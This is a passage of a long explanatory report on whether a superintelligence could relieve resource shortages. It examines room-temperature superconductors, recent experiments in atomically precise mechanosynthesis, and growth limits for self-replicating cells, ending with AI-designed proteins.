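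Even a material with that average would be unlikely to have strong coupling (λ). Fast vibrations raise ω, but slow ones contribute most to λ, so raising one tends to lower the other. Crystals of carbon with a little boron, for example, vibrate quickly but have a coupling of only 0.5 to 0.6 and calculated critical temperatures of 10 to 30 K. The best compromises Gao and colleagues found were two hydrides of lithium with silver or gold, which have critical temperatures of about 109 and 116 K by their preferred method. They conclude that room-temperature conventional superconductivity at ordinary pressure is "extremely unlikely", though no physical law forbids it.

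The two best candidates are also unstable. Their energies are 319 and 172 meV per atom above those of competing materials, several times the usual error in such calculations. Diamond, by comparison, is only 20 to 30 meV per atom less stable than graphite. The candidates are unstable because hydrides tend to be most stable when their charges balance, which makes them insulators, and a superconductor has to be a metal. Someone might make a candidate under pressure and then quench it. The Houston experiment shows that quenching can preserve a better state of a cuprate, but the cuprate's basic structure is already stable at ordinary pressure, which makes this much easier than preserving an unstable hydride.

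Trachenko and colleagues estimate what the constants of nature would allow in an ideal crystal, while Gao and colleagues look for actual combinations of elements that come close to that limit. The second result is more informative for planning a search. Gao and colleagues could still have missed promising compounds, since 20,000 metals are a small sample of the possibilities and the most complicated crystals are the hardest to calculate.

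Neither result sets a firm limit on unconventional superconductors, in which electrons pair through their effects on one another. Trachenko and colleagues extend their bound to such superconductors by noting that the critical temperatures of these materials are around one percent of a characteristic energy of the electrons. This pattern comes from known materials, and a new material might break it. Gao and colleagues' calculations don't cover unconventional superconductors.

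Recent experiments suggest that cuprates could be improved. *Strong electron pairs offer new hope for room-temperature superconductivity* (The Brighter Side) describes measurements showing that electron pairs in a bismuth cuprate are much stronger than its critical temperature would suggest. The pairs apparently lose their coordination before heat breaks them apart. A material that kept them coordinated might superconduct at higher temperatures, though nobody knows how to design one. Physicists are also still finding new families of high-temperature superconductors. They added nickel oxides in 2023, at about 80 K under pressure, and *镍氧化物超导转变温度突破100 K* (Zhu, 2026) reports that one has now reached 100.5 K, also under pressure.

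Researchers lack a theory that predicts unconventional superconductors, and a superintelligence might help most by finding one, since that depends largely on thinking and calculation. The theory might show, however, that no cuprate or nickel oxide can reach room temperature. A superintelligence could also do little about a proven shortage of suitable conventional compounds.

### Using AI to search for superconductors

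Researchers have found more than 7,000 superconductors, mostly by accident, and theory has predicted only about 20 of them, according to Päivi Törmä in Aalto University's *Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield thousands more*. Törmä leads SuperC, an international group that formed in 2023 and aims to find a room-temperature superconductor by 2033. The group uses machine learning to discard most candidates, assesses the rest with detailed quantum calculations, and then makes and tests the best in the laboratory.

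SuperC's first success is modest. The group searched a family of compounds whose atoms form a kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles and hexagons named after a Japanese style of basket weaving. In this pattern, many electrons can have nearly the same energy, which may help them pair. Researchers at Rice University melted the ingredients of two candidates together in an electric arc. Albu Mustaf, Sajilesh and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2*, report the results:

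| Compound | Predicted critical temperature | Measured critical temperature |
|---|---|---|
| YRu₃B₂ | 3.37 K | 0.81 K |
| LuRu₃B₂ | 1.88 K | 0.95 K |

Magnetic and heat-capacity measurements confirmed that nearly all of each sample superconducted, so these discoveries are well supported. But both materials need more cooling than Kamerlingh Onnes's mercury did. The screening had also initially rejected the lutetium compound, LuRu₃B₂, because its calculated vibrations suggested that the crystal might be unstable.

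The errors in the predictions are less serious than they look, because when coupling is weak, a small error in it produces a large error in the critical temperature. For the yttrium compound, theory gave a coupling of 0.477, and the measurements implied 0.44. In the formula that Albu Mustaf and colleagues use, that 8% difference alone changes the critical temperature by about 60%. Predictions can be much better for strongly coupled materials, as the lanthanum-scandium hydride shows. Theory is also improving. King's College London's *New method for predicting high-temperature superconducting materials* (2026) describes a calculation for cerium hydride that includes how electrons scatter off one another. It reproduces the critical temperature to within 1%, whereas earlier methods predicted only half the right value.

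Better predictions of critical temperature won't be enough if nobody can make the compounds. *The path to room-temperature superconductivity*, a research agenda by Prasankumar, Julian and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026, sets out two challenges. The group, which includes two leaders of the Houston experiment, wants researchers to spend less effort on calculating critical temperatures and more on the Prediction Challenge, which is to predict whether a compound is stable and how to synthesise it. The Engineering Challenge is to learn how pressure, light, nanometre-scale structure and other controls change a known superconductor, since nobody can yet predict the effects well. Such adjustments produced the 151 K cuprate, which no search for new compounds would have found.

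Machine-learning screening programs learn mostly from conventional superconductors, for which calculations work, so they are best at finding more of the materials that Gao and colleagues expect to fall short of room temperature. They could still find better wires for use at 77 K, which would be valuable even if room temperature proved unattainable.

### How much lossless transmission would save

American grids lose about 5% of the electricity they carry. If free superconductors replaced every line and transformer, customers would receive about 5% more electricity from the same power stations. An automated economy that doubled every year would grow by that much in just under a month.

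The real saving would be smaller. Superconductors have no resistance to a steady current, but most grids use alternating current, which reverses direction 100 or 120 times a second. Each reversal moves magnetic fields through the material, which wastes some energy. Operators could switch to direct current, but the converters also lose some energy.

The case for superconductors is stronger in Binder's lightweight solar grid, where removing the 1,000 km of transmission would cut the energy payback time from 10.4 days to 4.3. A superconducting line would achieve only part of that reduction because it would still need towers. Replacing the aluminium with a lossless conductor that took no energy to make would cut the payback time to roughly seven days. Engineers might save more by lowering the voltage. They use high voltage mainly to limit losses, so a superconducting line could carry more current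 at a lower voltage on shorter towers, or without towers.

Factories built beside the solar panels would achieve 4.3 days without a new material, and even a perfect power line could only match that. Superconductors would matter more where electricity users can't move, such as in cities far from sunny land.

Lossless lines probably would not make storage unnecessary by carrying solar power from the day side of the world to the night side, as some people hope, because building them would take too much energy. Even if a superconducting line took a tenth as much energy per kilometre to build as Binder's transmission system, a 10,000 km line would take about three times as much energy to build as the 12-hour batteries it replaced.

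Saving on refrigeration is also less important than it sounds. Thermodynamics sets the least work a refrigerator needs to remove one joule of heat from something at temperature T when its surroundings are at 300 K:

W = (300 − T) / T

Removing one joule of heat at 4.2 K and releasing it at room temperature takes a minimum of about 70 joules of work. The minimum falls to 2.9 joules at 77 K and 1.5 joules at 120 K, a plausible working temperature for a 151 K superconductor. Real refrigerators use several times these amounts. Cuprates made most of the possible energy saving available decades ago by allowing operation at nitrogen temperatures instead of helium temperatures. A room-temperature superconductor would eliminate the pumps, vacuum insulation and maintenance that cooling requires, which would help most with small or remote equipment.

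Törmä says that such materials could greatly reduce the energy used by computers and data centres, but Aalto University gives no figures. Swapping the copper wires in a chip for superconducting ones would save little by itself, because the energy a transistor wastes each time it charges a wire depends on the voltage and the wire's capacity to hold charge, not on the wire's resistance. Large savings would require a different kind of circuit.

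### Copper, rare earths and magnets

A room-temperature superconductor would relieve shortages of metal more than shortages of energy. Superconducting tape can carry a hundred times as much current as a copper wire of the same thickness, so much less conductor could do the same work. The benefit would be greatest in motors, generators and transformers, which need compact windings. Aluminium can already replace copper in most power cables, where bulk hardly matters, but it makes windings larger.

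Superconducting coils could also replace the rare-earth magnets in motors and generators, with little of the extra weight or lost efficiency of ordinary coils. In 2018 the European EcoSwing project demonstrated this with cuprate tape in a 3.6-megawatt wind turbine in Denmark. A comparable turbine with permanent magnets would need roughly two tons of them. The tape still contains rare earths, but only in a film about a micrometre thick. Since the method already works with refrigeration, cheaper tape could relieve much of the rare-earth shortage even without a room-temperature superconductor.

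Room-temperature superconductors would directly save little energy in motors. Motors use nearly half of the world's electricity, but large ones already turn about 95% of what they use into motion, and friction causes some of the remaining loss.

The best candidates so far contain scarce elements. Gao and colleagues' hydrides contain silver or gold, SuperC's compounds contain ruthenium, a platinum-group metal, and the world produces only a few tens of tons a year of scandium, another ingredient. A thin film might need too little of these elements for their scarcity to matter, but a thick cable would need far more.

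Fusion reactors are the most important use of strong magnets for an economy short of energy. In the most common design, a magnetic field holds a gas of hydrogen isotopes hot enough to fuse. If the gas pressure stays in proportion to the magnetic pressure, the power output from a given volume rises with the fourth power of the field, so doubling the field allows sixteen times the output. Cuprate tape has already made much stronger fields practical. In 2021, Commonwealth Fusion Systems and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a large magnet made with this tape at 20 tesla.

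A room-temperature superconductor would make the fusion reactor simpler, because its magnets would no longer need a refrigerator a metre or so from a gas at 100 million degrees. It would not allow much stronger fields, because the field pushes outward on the coils and they are held together by steel, whose strength doesn't depend on how well the coils conduct. The outward pressure is about 1,600 atmospheres at 20 tesla and would be four times as great at 40 tesla.

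## Atomically precise manufacturing

Atomically precise manufacturing means building objects by guiding molecules into chosen positions, so that each atom is where the design specifies. Its supporters expect it to turn cheap carbon into materials far stronger than steel and into tiny factories that copy themselves. If it worked in bulk, it would relieve shortages of machinery and structural metals, but it would still need energy and could not create scarce elements. Researchers can now place carbon atoms this way a few at a time, but nobody has built a machine that does it on a useful scale.

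### From Feynman's talk to *Nanosystems*

In a 1959 talk, Richard Feynman said he saw nothing in the laws of physics to prevent people from arranging atoms one by one. He suggested that a physicist might eventually make any substance a chemist could draw by putting the atoms in place, but he did not explain how to do this.

In 1981 the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed designing proteins as the first parts for molecular machines. His book *Nanosystems* (1992) analysed machines made of stiff, diamond-like carbon and remains the main technical case for atomically precise manufacturing.

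Drexler chose designs that were easy to analyse, even where better ones seemed likely. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of computers made of sliding diamond rods, which in 1992 were easier to analyse at this scale than electronic ones. Another design is a planetary gear of about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as in a molecule of haemoglobin. Drexler's sketch of a manipulator arm would have needed millions of atoms, but a later atom-by-atom design needed only 2,596.

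### How a tool places atoms

Chemists usually mix molecules and let them collide at random. Mechanosynthesis replaces the collisions with controlled motion:

1. A tool tip holds a reactive fragment, such as a pair of carbon atoms with a free bond.
2. A positioning mechanism lines the fragment up with a chosen atom on the workpiece.
3. The mechanism pushes the two together until they bond.
4. The mechanism pulls the tool back until a bond breaks. If the designer chose the tool well, the bond between tool and fragment breaks and the fragment stays behind.

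In atomically precise manufacturing, pushing the reactants together drives reactions, as heat does in ordinary chemistry. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) reports calculated energies for a tool that removes a hydrogen atom from silicon. The transfer releases about 2 electronvolts, but when the tool is some distance away, the atom must first cross a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts. At the experiment's temperature of 4 K, heat would almost never carry it across. As the tool moves closer, the barrier falls to zero and the atom transfers.

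### Why the tip must be stiff

Heat makes the tip vibrate, so it will sometimes bond to the wrong atom. If the machine holds the tip like a spring of stiffness k_s, the chance that the tip is more than a distance d off target at a given moment is

P = exp( −k_s d² / 2kT )

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Neighbouring sites on a diamond surface are about 0.25 nanometres apart, so a tip that strays by half that distance may react at the wrong one. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a chance of about six in a billion. Doubling the stiffness squares the probability, reducing it to about four in 10¹⁷.

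A spring with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre is soft by everyday standards, since a one-kilogram weight would stretch it by about a metre. But an arm becomes easier to bend when it is scaled down with the same proportions, which is why Drexler wanted to use diamond.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe Drexler's smallest assembler, a device with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms. It could work with an error rate as high as one in 100 million operations, and Drexler expected mature systems to achieve one in 10¹⁵. If placing each atom takes one operation, about 82% of the assemblers would have no errors even at the higher rate. Besides vibration, errors can occur when the wrong bond breaks as the tool withdraws, even if the tool was perfectly aimed.

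### From molecules to large objects

In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Chris Phoenix points out that a single tool placing a million atoms a second would take more than a billion years to build a gram of product. To make anything large, a factory needs trillions of tools working at once and a way to combine what they make.

Drexler's solution is convergent assembly, in which the smallest machines make tiny blocks, larger machines join these into bigger blocks, and so on. In the 1992 factory design that Freitas and Merkle summarise, small organic molecules enter in solution, and machinery sorts and orients them. Mills then join the molecules, with each station repeating one operation, and robotic arms assemble the resulting parts. After ten stages, the factory delivers an object weighing about a kilogram and measuring about 20 centimetres across, in about an hour.

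Every layer of the factory can pass on the same mass per hour because smaller machines work faster and more of them fit in the same area. A machine half as long, with parts moving at the same speed, completes twice as many operations per second because the parts travel half as far. Each block it handles has an eighth of the mass, so it processes a quarter as much material per second, but four times as many machines fit in the same area.

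These are Drexler's main estimates:

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Operations by each tool | more than a million a second |
| Output of the example factory | about a kilogram an hour |
| Waste heat at that output | roughly a kilowatt |
| Tensile strength of large parts | more than 50 gigapascals |
| Time for a production system to double | less than three hours |

The strength is more than a hundred times that of ordinary structural steel. The energy figure is less impressive than it looks, because the feedstock already contains a lot of chemical energy. A factory that took its carbon from carbon dioxide would need at least 33 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, about eight times the waste heat in the table and five times the minimum for iron.

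In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (2013), Drexler argues from computer models of stiff structures that factory-style systems could build with atomic precision at high throughput. But modelling individual parts leaves much of a factory's design unspecified. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix criticized earlier proposals for giving too little detail to estimate how difficult or useful a factory would be.

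### The argument between Smalley and Drexler

*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* recounts that in 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that self-replicating nanotechnology could threaten human existence. Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, replied in *Scientific American* in 2001 that nobody would ever build such machines.

Smalley objected that a machine's fingers would be too fat and too sticky to build things atom by atom. A chemical reaction involves perhaps a dozen nearby atoms as well as the one being moved, and he thought the machine would need a finger to control each of them. The fingers would not all fit, because they are made of atoms themselves. And an atom that bonded to a finger would often stay stuck to it.

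Drexler and several colleagues answered that nobody had proposed such fingers. In their designs, a tool holds one fragment by one bond, and the solid around the target keeps the other atoms in place. They added that enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, already control reactions without gripping every atom.

In a further exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he argued that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water can't make steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler replied that *Nanosystems* described machines doing dry chemistry without enzymes. Smalley answered that this brought back the mechanical control he had already ruled out, since pushing two molecules together along a simple path would rarely produce the intended reaction.

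The fat-fingers objection applied to a machine that Drexler had not proposed. The sticky-fingers objection raised a real problem, because a tool is useless if the wrong bond breaks. Which bond breaks depends on the particular atoms, so neither man could settle the question for all tools with a general argument. There was already some evidence against Smalley. Seven months before the last exchange, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Osaka reported using the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull a chosen silicon atom out of a surface and put one back into a gap, by mechanical contact alone.

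### The 2006 review

*A Matter of Size* (2006) is the US National Research Council's review of the government's nanotechnology programme. The review committee was asked whether molecular self-assembly could be used to manufacture materials and devices, and it held a workshop of experts in February 2005. It also considered the more ambitious systems that Drexler had in mind.

A National Academies committee concluded that people could calculate how atomically precise manufacturing systems might perform, but nobody could reliably predict the speeds, error rates or energy efficiencies they would eventually attain, or the best route to building them. Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* reports that the committee called the theoretical work "visionary engineering analysis" and wanted experiments to test the models.

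The committee treated Drexler's figures as estimates of what a factory would do if all its parts worked as modelled, which is still the right way to read them. It neither endorsed nor rejected his proposal. The experiments it wanted came almost twenty years later.

### What laboratories have done

In 1989 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, dragging them across cold nickel with a scanning tunnelling microscope. It took about 22 hours. Xenon hardly bonds to anything, so this was closer to arranging loose atoms than to building a material. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues at Osaka wrote the letters "Si" in silicon atoms bonded to the surface. They worked at room temperature, swapping about a dozen atoms between the surface and a microscope's tip in roughly an hour and a half.

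Other researchers pattern silicon by covering it with hydrogen and using electrons from the microscope to knock off selected hydrogen atoms. A gas then reacts only at the bare spots. Researchers have used this method to make transistors that work with a single phosphorus atom. But the gas molecules land in random orientations, and Barrera and colleagues note that precise placement has worked for only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic.

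The closest experiments to Drexler's proposal come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that hopes to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing. Its team includes Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have developed Drexler's ideas for decades. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp needle over a flat surface, and its users rarely know how the atoms at the needle's point are arranged. CBN instead uses tall molecules standing on a flat piece of silicon as its tools. A blunt silicon probe hangs above them, and the team builds on its flat end, which is tens of nanometres wide. Each molecule can both image this end and react with it.

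*Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) describes an early tool that carries a single carbon atom with two hydrogens attached. The later experiments mostly use a small cage of carbon atoms with a germanium atom at the top. Three legs fix the cage to the silicon, and the germanium holds a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) describe how they transfer the carbon pair. They first strip two hydrogen atoms from the probe, leaving two reactive silicon atoms. Away from the building site, they raise the voltage to remove the iodine cap. They then line up the tool, set the voltage to zero and bring the two sides together. If nothing happens, they try again, going 50 picometres (less than half the length of the carbon pair) deeper each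 time. When they draw back after a successful attempt, the carbon pair separates from the germanium and bonds to both silicon atoms.

In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating. The table gives the success rates from all three experiments.

| Operation | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
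| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the neighbouring pair too | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove one silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

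The largest carbon pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 atoms. The four-carbon chains matter more because they show that a tool can attach carbon atoms to those an earlier tool placed. Nobody had reported this structure on silicon before.

These results refute the claim that mechanical control cannot produce a chosen reaction. One molecule with one reactive end was enough, so the problem of fat fingers did not arise. Stickiness was a problem on bare silicon, where the tool often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead of leaving carbon behind. With a hydrogen coating, this happened at most once in 351 attempts. Blue and colleagues also used the stickiness to remove silicon deliberately. They replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, which grips the pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon every time, and they used it to cut an L-shaped pattern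 about ten atoms in size.

Smalley may still be right that many reactions won't work this way. The team has shown only a few that do, with three elements on one kind of surface. Drexler's machines would need reliable ways to build diamond in three dimensions.

The error rates are also far too high for a machine. Multiplying the success rates for the four steps that build two four-carbon chains gives about a 70% chance of placing all eight atoms correctly. Overall, Cowie and colleagues failed in about 7% of their attempts, roughly seven million times the error rate that Drexler's smallest assembler could tolerate. Thermal vibration can't explain most of these failures, since the experiments ran at 4 K. In nine cases the tool took a nearby hydrogen atom, perhaps because the molecule bent or the aim was slightly off. Better tools and positioning might prevent that. Some reactions look possible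 at higher temperatures, since 100 of the 163 silicon removals took place at 77 K.

### How far this is from a gram an hour

Cowie and colleagues report success rates but not how long each placement took. They take a new image after every approach, so placing each carbon pair probably takes at least ten minutes. At ten minutes a pair, the rate would be 12 atoms an hour. A gram of carbon contains 5 × 10²² atoms, so making a gram an hour would require a rate about 4 × 10²¹ times higher.

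Running more microscopes would not close that gap, because a billion of them would still need nearly 500 million years to make one gram.

Machines that copied themselves could quickly scale up from placing single atoms to making grams of material. At Drexler's rate of a million operations a second each, 14 trillion tools could place enough atoms to make a gram an hour. If each tool belonged to a 20-million-atom assembler, all the assemblers together would weigh about six milligrams. One assembler would need about 44 doublings to become 14 trillion, which would take five and a half days at three hours per doubling.

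The hard part is building the first assembler. At 12 atoms an hour, a microscope would take about 190 years to assemble 20 million atoms, even without mistakes. Each tool molecule in the Ottawa experiments also works only once before the team moves to a fresh one, whereas an assembler would have to reload its own tools millions of times. In a forum discussion that gene-h (2026) started about the carbon results, a commenter posting as jeremybarton, the name of one of the team's members, wrote that the basic science was done and that the next question was how to get large numbers of manipulators. The commenter suggested either using the new method to build manipulators that copy themselves or starting with cruder ones made from proteins and DNA.

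A superintelligence could help a great deal with design by searching for better tools, planning shorter building sequences and looking for a first machine that needs far fewer atoms. But calculation alone has not been a reliable guide so far. Cowie and colleagues estimated that the germanium–carbon bond, which has to break, is about 1% stronger than the silicon–carbon bond, which has to hold, but in the experiments the germanium–carbon bond broke almost every time. More accurate calculations might have predicted this, but somebody would still have had to check, and checking each new reaction could add a delay.

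### Which shortages it would relieve

Atomically precise manufacturing rearranges atoms but cannot turn one element into another. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler acknowledged that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist" (quoted in Freitas, *Nanomedicine, Volume I*).

The best use of atomically precise manufacturing would be to replace metals valued for their strength. To hold a load of about 100 tons, a rod of structural steel that yields at 350 megapascals must weigh at least 22 kilograms per metre. A rod of diamond-like carbon with the strength Drexler estimated would weigh about 70 grams per metre. Taking carbon from carbon dioxide requires five times as much energy per kilogram as taking iron from ore, at the thermodynamic minimum for each, but the carbon rod is so much lighter that it would need only about a sixtieth as much energy as the steel one.

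Few parts would save that much. Engineers often size a column or machine frame to limit how far it bends or shortens under load, so stiffness matters more than strength. Diamond is about five times as stiff as steel and less than half as dense, so a diamond part that shortens no more than a steel one under the same load would weigh about a twelfth as much. That reduces the minimum energy by a factor of only about 2.4. Iron isn't scarce, so replacing steel would mainly save energy, furnaces and transport.

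Ordinary manufacturing may achieve some of this gain first. Individual carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon one atom thick, can reach the strengths Drexler described. Goerzen, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Adoption of Carbon Nanotubes*, report that after some 30 years of research, many of the early problems with making and processing nanotubes have been overcome and they are now in substantial industrial use. Fibres spun from nanotubes are much weaker than single tubes because neighbouring tubes slide past one another. A factory that could bond the tubes together precisely might make stronger fibres. It might also make better carbon wires, though today's best nanotube fibres conduct only about a fifth as well as copper of the same thickness.

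Where a device relies on an element's chemistry, precise placement can make a small amount go further but may not remove the need for it. For example, some electrolyzers, which split water into hydrogen and oxygen, use iridium as a catalyst because very few other materials survive the acid and high voltage inside. Iridium is one of the rarest metals. These electrolyzers need roughly 0.4 grams per kilowatt, so a terawatt of them would take 400 tons, about 50 years of world production. Only about a tenth of the iridium atoms lie on the surface of the catalyst, where the reaction happens. Perfect atomic placement could put every atom there and reduce the need to about 40 tons, which is still five years of production. Alkaline electrolyzers avoid iridium by using nickel, but engineers can already build those without atomically precise manufacturing.

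Even a machine made almost entirely of carbon and hydrogen may need traces of other elements. In one self-copying design that Freitas and Merkle describe, each new assembler requires 30 atoms of silicon and 30 of tin for its tool tips. Neither element is rare enough for such small amounts to matter, but the machine couldn't copy itself without them.

Freitas and Merkle expect the basic cost of mature molecular manufacturing to come mostly from raw materials, at 10 to 50 cents a kilogram for feedstocks such as propane. That would end most shortages of machinery, since factories could make more factories almost as cheaply as anything else. But propane is a fossil fuel, and a large economy avoiding fossil fuels would have to spend energy getting its carbon from the air.

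### Why power would still limit growth

Cheap machinery would remove the obstacle that kept Binder's solar economy from growing as fast as its power grid, but it would do less to speed up the grid itself. Binder argues that nanotechnology that stores power overnight and sends it across a country would still take weeks to double. Even with atomically precise manufacturing, chemical bonds would limit the batteries and electrical resistance would limit the cables.

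An economy that did everything beside its solar panels, and only while the sun shone, could avoid most of this overhead. The thickness of the panels would then determine how fast it could grow. With today's methods of making materials, such panels would generate the energy used to make them in 1.7 days, and they would double in about nine days when factories and delays are included. Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days for more advanced machines.

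Drexler assumed a supply of suitable feedstock for his three-hour figure. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further, describing factories that double every hour on sunlight and air. The energy available from sunlight means such factories would have to be very light. A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. At 25% efficiency, that could turn carbon dioxide into at most 5.5 grams of solid carbon an hour. Machines could therefore double every hour only if they weighed less than about 8 grams for each square metre of sunlight they collected. That is less than a tenth of the weight of Binder's plastic panels, and equivalent to a layer of diamond about two thousandths of a millimetre thick. With a kilogram of equipment per square metre, doubling would take at least five days.

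## Manufacturing with proteins and living cells

Living cells already do much of what Drexler hoped his machines would do. They build complex molecules to order from common elements, and some copy themselves within hours, which shows that fast self-replication is physically possible. But cells make few of the things that an economy short of copper, steel or machine tools would need.

### The argument from biology

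Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe algae as microscopic solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day. Like all cells, algae contain ribosomes, which make proteins by joining amino acids in the order that a strand of genetic material specifies. Given different instructions, the same ribosome can make a different protein. Some proteins are enzymes, which speed up particular reactions and so help organisms make other materials, such as bone and wood.

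Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to improve greatly on biological designs, because evolution mostly finds designs it can reach through small changes that are each useful on their own. If a structure needs five genes and a tenth of the population carries each one, only one organism in 100,000 will have the full set, whereas an engineer could add all five at once. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that ribosomes could make the first tools for placing individual atoms, and that these tools would then build with stronger materials than protein.

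The ribosome shows how fast such machinery can be. A bacterial ribosome adds up to 20 amino acids a second and contains about 7,500, so it could make the protein for another ribosome in just over six minutes. This is analogous to the payback time of Binder's solar grid. By the same formula, ribosomes that made only ribosomes would take at least four minutes to double. The gut bacterium *E. coli* doubles in about 20 minutes in a rich broth.

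Ribosomes also get one in every few thousand amino acids wrong, which is more than 10,000 times the error rate that Drexler's smallest assembler could tolerate. Cells survive because many of these errors are harmless and because cells break down and replace faulty proteins. A self-replicating system can therefore be quite inaccurate if it repairs itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares call protein a weak building material because the forces that keep it folded are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. The folding forces are that weak, but strong covalent bonds, like those in diamond, join the amino acids along the chain. Many weak bonds side by side can also make a strong material. Spider silk relies heavily on them and withstands about a gigapascal, nearly three times the stress at which structural steel yields. Weak bonds also help in manufacturing because they let an enzyme release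 its product, which avoids the stickiness that worried Smalley.

### What animals show about machines

In a research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the number of machines might eventually double in days or weeks. They base this on fruit flies and rats, which have brains, and note that rat populations can double in about six weeks. They set bacteria aside as perhaps too simple to build complex machines.

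They also try a calculation that doesn't depend on animals. By their estimate, 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, about a billion times as many as manufacturers had made by 2025. They then extrapolate how much faster robot production would become with that much experience. The doubling time falls to a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on moderate ones and less than a second on the most aggressive. A range this wide gives little support to the estimate based on animals.

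Flies and rats are poor models for industry because their food already contains many of the complex molecules they need. A fly larva, for example, gets sugars, amino acids and vitamins from yeast and rotting fruit. The doubling time of a fly population therefore covers only the last stage of production, like the time a factory takes to assemble finished motors and chips. Algae and plants are a fairer comparison because they start from air, water, minerals and sunlight, but trees and other plants that build large rigid structures take years to do so.

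### How fast cyanobacteria grow

Cyanobacteria, or photosynthetic bacteria, are the best case for fast growth from raw materials. *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis for biosynthesis* reports a strain that doubles in 1.9 hours. To grow that fast, it needs constant light, a temperature of 41 °C and gas containing 3% carbon dioxide, about 70 times the level in ordinary air. A closely related laboratory strain takes about 4.1 hours under similar conditions. *Toward Sustainability* reports that another widely used species takes five or six hours even with extra carbon dioxide, and lists slow growth among the main obstacles to using photosynthetic microbes in industry.

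Cells can only grow this fast in a very thin layer. Algae might store 3% of the sunlight at a sunny site, which averages 200 watts per square metre. A gram of dry cells contains about 20 kilojoules, so each square metre could produce about 26 grams a day. At that rate, a population doubling every 1.9 hours could weigh only about 3 grams per square metre.

Cyanobacteria also can't do most of what an economy needs. The best laboratory devices draw roughly half a watt of electricity per square metre from living cells, whereas Binder's plastic panels would deliver about 40 watts. The cells don't build large rigid structures or send energy over long distances. A redesigned cell couldn't make aluminium metal in water either, because the voltage needed to free the metal would release hydrogen from the water first.

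### What would stop one gram from doubling every day

One gram of cells that doubled every day would become 2⁵⁰ grams, or 1.1 billion tons, after 50 days. If the cells doubled every 1.9 hours, this would take four days. In practice, they would run out of nutrients or light long before then.

Suppose the gram starts in a pond one square metre in area and 30 centimetres deep, with 0.1 milligrams of phosphorus per litre, or 30 milligrams in total. Dry cells are about 0.9% phosphorus, so the pond can support only 3.3 grams of them, and growth stops on the second day. If someone adds fertiliser, growth continues until the sixth day, when the cells would have to add 32 grams to double again but have only enough sunlight for 26.

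Growth could continue for longer if robots spread the cells into new, fertilised ponds every day. But dry cells are about 6% nitrogen, and on day 44 the cells would need 530,000 tons of it, more than the roughly 410,000 tons in the ammonia the world makes each day. They would then weigh about nine million tons, less than a hundredth of the billion-ton figure, and would need ponds covering an area nearly the size of Germany.

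| What runs out | Day |
|---|---|
| Phosphorus in the original pond | 2 |
| Sunlight on that pond, with fertiliser | 6 |
| World production of nitrogen fertiliser | 44 |
| World production of phosphorus, if the cells take nitrogen from the air | 45 |
| Sunlight on the whole Earth, with unlimited nutrients | 55 |

Fertiliser production could expand, but it would have to double every day to keep up, and fertiliser plants are made of steel.

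### Proteins designed by AI

AI systems can already design small proteins that work in the laboratory. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described tests of its general-purpose models. Researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where a small new protein should attach to each. The model wrote code to generate suitable shapes. A specialised program then proposed amino-acid sequences that would fold into those shapes, and other programs helped choose which to make.

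OpenAI's laboratory partner, Onava, tested 322 of the proteins and found that 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports between one and 18 successes per target. According to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, some scientists suspect that language models partly reproduce their training data. However, the model proposed two sequences for a single new shape that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding, which counts against simple memorisation.

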